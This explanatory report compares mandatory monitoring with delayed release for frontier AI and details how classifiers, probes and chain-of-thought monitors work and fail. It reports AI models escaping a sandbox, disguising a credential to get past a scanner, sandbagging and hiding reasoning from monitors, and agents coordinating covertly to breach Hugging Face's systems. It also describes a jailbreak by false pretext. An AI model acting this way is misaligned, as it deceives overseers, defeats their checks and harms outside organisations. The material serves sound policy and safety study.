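# Mandatory Monitoring or Delayed Release: Two Ways to Govern Frontier AI Models

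## The question and the terms it uses

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of two American companies that build the most capable AI models published essays asking for limits on how such models advance. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined five principles for legislation. One, as quoted in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, is "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman lead OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

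Both essays start from the worry that a powerful model could reach the public before anyone outside the company can check it or stop it. There are two main remedies. One is to require developers to build monitoring into the models they deploy, so that dangerous requests and behaviour are noticed in time to act. This addresses harm that would otherwise continue unnoticed. The other is to delay releases until an oversight regime exists, meaning the rules, testing bodies, staff and powers that an outsider needs to check a model and stop it. The delay is meant to prevent a model from being released while nobody has the skill to judge it or the authority to block it.

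### Who and what the remedies cover

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so laws set thresholds for the computing power used in training, the cost of training or the company's revenue.

*Release* means making a model available to people outside the company that developed it. A developer can do this through a product such as a chatbot, through a programming interface that other companies' software calls, or by publishing the model's weights, which are the numerical values it learned in training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. The developer can cut off a customer's access to a chatbot, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

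*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for building the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, in which a tool exists but is not yet in operation. An internally deployed model is already in use and producing value, but only within the company. It may also operate under looser restrictions than a public model. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and an internal model may have access to private code or be able to launch training runs. Regulators can learn about a public product from user reports, outside research and press coverage. Kwon and Casper conclude that, without these sources, regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist.

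*Built-in monitoring* is the set of tools that a developer runs alongside a model to record, check and flag what users ask and what the model does. Much of the checking is done by *classifiers*, smaller models that score a request, an answer or an action for a given kind of harm. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for code to break into a hospital's network. A classifier scores the request as probable hacking, the system refuses it, and a record goes to a human reviewer. Monitoring can cover a company's own staff and AI agents as well as its customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in an appendix on internal use, distinguishes checks made after the fact from interventions that block an action. The distinction also matters outside the company, because a flag reviewed after an action can't prevent it.

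### Delay of release and pause

A *delay of release* keeps a model from people outside the company for a time. A *pause* halts training or development. A company can delay a release for months without slowing its research, so people are wrong to use the two terms interchangeably.

A company can use a model internally without releasing it, as Anthropic did with "Model 2". In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had this unreleased model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, its strongest line. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release it but used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The engineers building Anthropic's next models had access to it, though customers did not. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many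 exploratory versions it never meant to release, so this was not a safety hold. But a company could also use a model internally while holding it back for safety, and a rule that took effect only at release would not cover that use. Kwon and Casper found this gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025 whose enforcement provisions apply only once a system goes outside the company.

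Press coverage of Amodei's November essay ran the terms together. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, wrote that the company was "pumping the brakes on the release of its next AI model", and in the next sentence that it had pushed back the model's training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, likewise attached the six weeks to a release. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* keeps the measures apart, and there were four of them:

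- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. By the definition above this is a pause, though a small one, covering one model at one company.
- It held back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, in Amodei's words "limiting its use while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls".
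- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for misuse. This is the delay of release, and it was not a complete stop. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had gone on releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top lines.
- It adopted a *waiting period*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

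The developers call all this "pacing", which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) called the "more anodyne term". The term is also vague, since it can mean a two-week wait or a year without training.

The word "pause" also leaves unclear who would pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this is an argument against one country or company pausing alone, and that Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause that bound everybody. The objection is fair, because a pause by one developer has different drawbacks from a pause by all of them, and an argument against the first may not apply to the second.

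A ban differs from a delayed release, which ends on a date or when someone meets a condition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### The timing problem

The Collingridge dilemma is the standard account of why it is difficult to wait until something goes wrong and then make rules. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it cheaply, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. An early British royal commission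 thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

Frontier models are hard to assess before release and hard to withdraw afterward. Before release, a developer has test results but no evidence from public use, and the tests are becoming less informative. In its August report, Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured gains in capability. After release, customers build products and working routines on the model, and if the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back. Financial commitments also make a release harder to reverse. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation less than two weeks before it announced its delays. Investors do not always push for speed, though. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the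 announcement.

The time between the two halves also seems to be shrinking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press. Competition also pushes companies to move faster than legislatures usually do. Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

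Each remedy addresses one half of the dilemma. Monitoring reduces ignorance by shortening the time between the first harm and someone learning of it. However, most of what people can learn from it about public use comes after release, when entrenchment has already begun. Delay postpones entrenchment, which extends the period when changes are still easy to make. It does little to reduce ignorance unless somebody spends the time testing the model, hiring inspectors or writing the law.

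Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, and advised decision-makers to prefer technologies they could correct later at low cost. By that standard, a model does fairly well if it runs only on its developer's computers, is monitored and can be shut off, while an open-weight model does badly. The standard does not settle how long developers should wait before releasing either kind of model.

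### Four combinations

Monitoring and delayed release address different failures. In one imaginary case, a model passes every test a regulator can think of, and three months after release a criminal group finds a way to run fraud with it. A longer delay would probably not have helped, because the weakness appeared only after many people with bad intentions had tried the model. Monitoring might have caught it. In another, a developer publishes the weights of a model that can give serious help with a biological weapon. The developer cannot monitor how the model is used, because it runs on other people's machines. Only a decision made before release could have prevented the harm.

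A government or a company can therefore adopt either remedy without the other, or both, or neither.

| Combination | What happens to a new model | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The developer releases it when ready and does not watch its use | Harm can spread unseen from a model that no outsider has checked |
| Monitoring only | The developer releases it on its own schedule, with recording and classifiers running | The public has the model before outsiders can judge it |
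| Delay only | Outsiders get time to test it or make rules, but nobody watches it after release | Harms that appear only in use |
| Both | The model waits, and the developer watches it once it is out | Use inside the company, unless the rules reach that too |

Real positions only approximate these rows. In August 2026, Anthropic's position was close to the second row. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models so long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI was slowing down at the time. A fixed period of government testing, taken alone, belongs in the third row. President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

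By the end of November Anthropic had moved to the fourth row ("both"). It was holding back releases until its misuse classifiers were good enough, so the length of the delay depended on the state of its monitoring. OpenAI's proposal similarly makes ease of monitoring the first test for going further.

### How the question arose

These remedies predate the current debate. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, its text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Over the next nine months it published larger and larger versions, a practice now known as *staged release*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer did so. The first laws aimed at frontier models came in 2025. The European Union's duties for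 general-purpose AI took effect in August, California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google over the following two months. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and halted the rollout of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. The November essays appeared a few weeks after midterm elections that give Democrats control of both houses of Congress from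 January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may not welcome one that passes.

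## How a deployed model is monitored

OpenAI runs two monitoring systems alongside GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. (It later held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.) One system monitors for misuse, in which a person tries to get dangerous help from the model. The other monitors for misalignment, in which the model does something its user never asked for, such as deleting data or using a password it came across. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both systems in enough detail to trace a single request through them.

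### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a coding agent built on Astra whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in her company's web server. A small, fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry, the areas in which OpenAI applies its misuse system. Only conversations that do, like hers, go on to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which classifies Astra's response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Help with one flaw on one server might be allowed, but help with hunting for flaws at scale would be blocked unless she belonged to OpenAI's programme for vetted security researchers.

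Astra then starts to reason, run commands and write an answer. In higher-risk uses, another classifier tracks the model's internal activity as it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the answer ends, and otherwise the text resumes.

If the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it to log in to another machine, the misuse system may have nothing to flag, because the user has done nothing wrong. The misalignment monitor examines the agent's reasoning and actions along with the conversation, and it can pause or end the session. But it runs alongside the agent, so the login may already have happened. OpenAI says that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. After the monitor intervenes, some products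 show the user an explanation and let them decide whether the agent should continue. A business customer can also have alerts sent to its own security team.

The provider keeps a record of all this for a period that depends on its policies and the customer's contract. Flags also count against the account. At OpenAI, an account that reaches a set level of risk gets a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a human review. The company may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, withdraw the account's access to the most capable biology or cyber features, or suspend or ban it.

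### What each kind of monitor can see

| Monitor | What it sees | Who gets the result | When it acts | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | The text of the request and the answer | The serving system, and reviewers for some flags | At once | Harm spread over many innocent-looking requests |
| Probes | The model's internal activity as it runs | The serving system | At once | Harms outside the examples used to train them |
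| Chain-of-thought monitor | The reasoning the model writes down | The developer, sometimes the customer | Usually just afterwards | Reasoning the model does not write down |
| Action monitor | Commands, tool calls and their results | The developer, sometimes the customer | Before a command or just after it | Whether a bad result was deliberate |
| Account pattern detection | Flags and usage over time | The developer's enforcement staff | Afterwards | Work split between unconnected accounts or companies |
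| Logs with identifiers | Which agent did what, and for whom | Investigators | Afterwards | Steps that carry no identifier |

**Classifiers.** Anthropic's first public design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The company has since changed this because an answer can look harmless when it is checked without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that scores the prompt and then scores the answer in the context of the prompt, a batch of words at a time, as the model produces it, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Classifiers cover only the subjects their developers train them on. Anthropic trained these on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't protect against fraud.

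A linear probe estimates the probability of harm from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies the activations *a* by learned weights *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses a function σ to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1, written *p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*). The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. One odd token can make the score spike, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged it over a sliding window of tokens during training. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune its version separately for each one.

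**Chain-of-thought monitors** read the intermediate steps that models such as Astra write out before they answer or act. The monitor is usually a second language model that looks for signs of harmful intent. According to OpenAI, actions alone are usually enough to reveal a highly destructive act, but they can't distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions also look much the same whether it couldn't do the task or was holding back. Outsiders often get a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

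Action monitors check the commands an agent runs. A sequence of commands can be harmful even if each one is harmless on its own, as when an agent reads a customer list, compresses it and then opens a connection to an outside server. Developers can check commands before or after they run. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to judge certain risky commands before they run, and it can refuse them. The misalignment monitor checks more widely, but only while the agent is already working. Checking every step in advance would catch more problems in time, but the agent would have to wait for each check.

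**Account patterns and logs.** OpenAI's threat model includes a user who combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole. A classifier that looks at only one exchange cannot detect this, so the developer needs records of the steps and an identifier that links them. Some requests to OpenAI's programming interface carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI still monitors these requests and can send an alert, but it cannot join them into one history or automatically pause the conversation. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can choose to attach a "safety identifier" for each of its users, which lets OpenAI restrict one person without cutting off everyone else. When many copies of a model run at once, an identifier for each agent helps investigators determine which copy acted and on whose instructions.

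### What monitoring costs

Anthropic reported that its 2025 classifier system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

The exchange classifier was harder to beat but used about 50% more compute than the earlier design. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by adding a lighter classifier that checked all traffic first and passed on about 10% of it. This first classifier could tolerate many false flags because a flag led only to a closer check, not a refusal. Together with other engineering improvements, this cut the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4. They then used a probe for the first check and combined a probe with a conventional classifier for the closer one. The final system used less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange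 classifier alone. Applying these ratios to the 2025 figure suggests an overhead of around 1%, but only roughly, because the classifiers guarded different models.

Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic without letting it block anything, and the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those users were presumably asking for something dangerous, so the share of exchanges it would have wrongly refused is lower.

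People who work near a dangerous subject probably meet refusals far more often. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%, because it includes refusals by the model itself as well as blocks by a monitor, and because the test set was built to probe the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Still, a virologist should expect a rate closer to SecureBio's.

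Detection rates are harder to interpret. Anthropic paid testers to try to get past its classifiers. They found one serious weakness per about 53,000 attempts against the two-classifier design and one per 113,000 against the exchange classifier, though the second rate is based on only two successes. More than 1,700 hours of testing against the final system produced no single method that got answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. These results measure resistance to determined attackers. They don't measure what share of everyday misuse the classifiers catch, which is also hard to determine from production records because missed cases aren't flagged.

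Monitoring an agent takes more compute than screening chat because another model has to read long records of reasoning and commands. OpenAI has added this monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short companion to the system card, describes the compute required only as "significant".

Monitoring is also limited by how much people can review. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks taken from its own staff's work and graded each result for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 4. It gave 34 results a grade of 3 or higher, meaning behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to. Another 13.62%, or roughly 7,400 tasks, got a 1 or a 2, often for overstating success. A team could examine all 34 in a day or two but could not give 7,400 the same care, so the value of monitoring depends largely on the threshold for human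 review.

### Why chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, describes chain-of-thought monitoring in its subtitle as a "new and fragile opportunity". The opportunity exists because current models need to write out their steps to solve hard problems, so a complicated plan tends to leave traces in the text. This is not guaranteed to continue.

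Training can remove those traces. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader takes points off whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, but doesn't detect the cheating itself, the model's score rises just as much when it stops writing about cheating as when it stops cheating. Training can therefore produce a model that still cheats without the developer's monitor finding anything.

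Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore have to keep it out of the grading. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT [chain-of-thought] grading pressures" in Astra's case. This is weaker than a promise that no grader ever sees the reasoning, and "direct" leaves room for indirect pressure. Protecting the reasoning also limits how developers can use a monitor's alerts. They can stop an agent in response to an alert, but penalizing the model for it during training may make the monitor less reliable.

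Keeping graders away does not solve the whole problem. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined two warning signs. One is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, because a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning gives a monitor less to examine. The other is how far a model can shape its reasoning when told to. Models that had become better at predicting text in the first stage of training did better without written reasoning, and so did models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. Much of this is ordinary progress in making models more capable, and the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as the models improve.

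These signs are indirect. Inc. Russia, reporting on the study, notes that the ability to control reasoning does not prove deceit, and that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. It also describes an economic pressure that earlier OpenAI work identified. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing, so a company that serves millions of requests has a reason to choose the one that is harder to monitor.

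Some outside experts worry most about Astra's architecture. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its computation before it produces any text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He asked for an industry standard on monitorability.

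Any such standard would need a way to measure monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores, both assigned by another language model. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The frontier models of October 2025 scored well, but Emmons and colleagues warn that the method measures how models write by default and does not test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

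### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

A year later, OpenAI listed lower monitorability among the most important facts about Astra's launch. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI first measured this without encouraging Astra to hide anything. Astra did a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about it. In one kind of test, the researchers added a hint to a problem and asked the monitor whether the hint had changed Astra's answer. The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

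Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning, and generally also when it saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors the model in use. Most of the drop in the reasoning-only score came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. When the reasoning was of equal length, the gap mostly closed, but not in every test. On some health questions, a patient's stated opinion swayed the answer, while the justification in the reasoning appeared independent of that opinion.

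Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but part of that gain does not reflect better behavior. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra hid them in more obvious places.

OpenAI and AISI also tested how far Astra could shape or hide its reasoning when told to, and how much it could do without any reasoning.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
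|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning-only monitor caught, when the model had instructions to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

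The instructions in the first two rows are deliberately odd, such as alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something unrelated. In March 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, Astra could follow such instructions through very long stretches of reasoning. AISI cautions that its maths figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

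The last row concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of the sandbagging from either model, even when it could see the full record. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This is also a problem for delayed release, because a government's pre-release tests depend on the model performing as well as it can.

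Monitors did much better with conspicuous acts. When Astra attacked a planted target on instruction, a monitor that saw everything caught every successful attack. Telling Astra that its reasoning was being monitored made it write less, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning then missed some of the attacks. In tests of sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that saw the full record, but it sometimes kept the production system from assigning the top priority, which pages the security team. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so if a harmful task needs long reasoning, that reasoning should still be visible.

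OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that most of the bad results came from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol did. The second claim has good evidence from a test that counted the models' actions rather than relying on their chain of thought. Given a tempting but forbidden shortcut on very hard hacking problems, Sol tried it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. The simulation of staff coding work is weaker evidence. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, but OpenAI judged misalignment by reading the chain of thought, which had become less informative. Some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that Astra no longer wrote about.

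### Three hard cases

Every monitor described so far works only if the developer, or a company working with it, runs the model. The classifiers run on the provider's servers, between the user and the model. Probes need the activations, which exist only on the machine running the model, and account enforcement requires the user to have an account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own computer bypasses all of these. The developer could release a monitor with the weights, but the user could delete it. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests keeps that behavior when downloaded, but further training can remove it.

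*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but that readiness "holds only against a cooperative deployer" and users of low to medium capability. Some copies of open-weight models can be monitored too, because a cloud company that hosts one can run classifiers and keep logs as a developer would. The duty to monitor would then fall on the host, but a user who objected could move to a host with fewer checks or to her own hardware.

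To protect privacy or confidentiality, some businesses will use a model only if the provider stores none of their data. Monitoring during the conversation can still work, because it needs the text only while the model is answering. OpenAI says its misalignment monitor preserves these "Zero Data Retention" commitments. As a result, it cannot always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation.

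The larger problem with not storing text is that an investigator cannot go back over last month's requests when a new kind of attack comes to light, or connect a series of steps that each look harmless. A provider could delete the text and keep a count of flags. Investigators would then know that an account was suspicious, but not why. The customer can also receive alerts and investigate them itself. That works when the danger is a misbehaving agent or a rogue employee, but not when the customer is misusing the model.

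When an agent is used only inside the company, the developer can see almost everything, including the raw reasoning and internal activations, and no customer's contract restricts monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring, in order: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company applies this system to all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, and to its staff's use of Codex. The people who receive alerts can stop the work, and in one September incident a person began reviewing an alert three minutes after it arrived.

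An internal agent may also work on the systems that are supposed to monitor it. OpenAI's sabotage tests for Astra included disabling monitoring and moving protected weights, which an agent in a customer's chat window could rarely attempt. Alerts go to the company's own staff, who decide which ones matter, whether to stop a valuable training run, and whether to tell anyone outside the company.

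## What monitoring has caught and what it has missed

Five well-documented cases show how monitoring has worked in practice. In two of them, the developer noticed the problem while it was happening. In the other three, models broke into other organisations' computers during testing or training, and the developer found out between nine days and about three months later.

| Case | Where the model was running | Who noticed first | When the developer found out |
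|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude (2025) | Public product | Anthropic | During the campaign |
| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Limited use inside OpenAI | OpenAI | During use |
| Breach of Hugging Face (July 2026) | Testing inside OpenAI | Hugging Face | Nine days after agents entered its production systems |
| Intrusions at three organisations (from April 2026) | Testing with an outside contractor | Anthropic | About three months after the earliest |
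| Medicare statistics portal (June 2026) | Training at OpenAI | OpenAI | About two months afterwards |

The developers wrote most of the accounts of these cases. The table leaves out failures that nobody has noticed and requests that classifiers routinely block.

### Misuse that showed up in accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity on Claude. Two months later it published its Threat Intelligence team's findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the report in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it was a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. The targets were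 about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

The false story got the group past Claude's refusals. A story like that can also get past a classifier that looks at one exchange at a time, because real security firms send such requests. It is less convincing when checked against the account's whole history.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. It also added classifiers and updated its detection systems to recognise similar patterns. So monitoring disrupted the campaign but didn't prevent it, since the campaign had already affected some organisations.

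Anthropic has continued to find cases of misuse. Malpedia, a public index of threat reports, tags the company's September 2026 misuse report with 37 group codes. The count is a rough sign that the team behind the report is productive, but it doesn't measure what share of serious misuse the team finds.

### Closer monitoring of a long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a model that can work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While monitoring this use, OpenAI saw behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two examples.

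In the first example, the model was working on a public programming contest, and OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal chat. Under the contest's rules, contestants were supposed to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then posted its entry on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. In the second example, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it. The model openly described what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

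A check on single actions can miss this kind of behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

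The evidence that the new monitor caused the improvement is fairly thin. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of earlier failures, and the model doesn't always repeat the same actions in a replay. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. Another reviewer might have rated it more severe. Because the replays covered only known failures, they provide little evidence about new kinds of failure or false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it deliberately made the first version cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less.

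OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff found evidence that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face during tests that its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. One was an internal research model it never meant to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and sandbox. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible.

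Agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They could also reach the internet through it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the server as a message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

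METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. This sequence comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a shorter companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

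- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the test and to the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** After heavy agent activity had knocked the package server offline, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
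- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **11 July.** Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. They eventually ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.
- **19 July.** A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were by then attacking too.
- **20 July.** OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

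Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Detection worked on 27 June, when an alert led responders to the right test two weeks before the breach, but people then mishandled the information. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating, though responders had traced the board eight days earlier.

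Hugging Face noticed the attack without access to the agents' reasoning. It cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they reached its production systems, according to a timeline by the blogger Dubach. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). From these it could tell what the agents had done, but not whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies made the connection when they found they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

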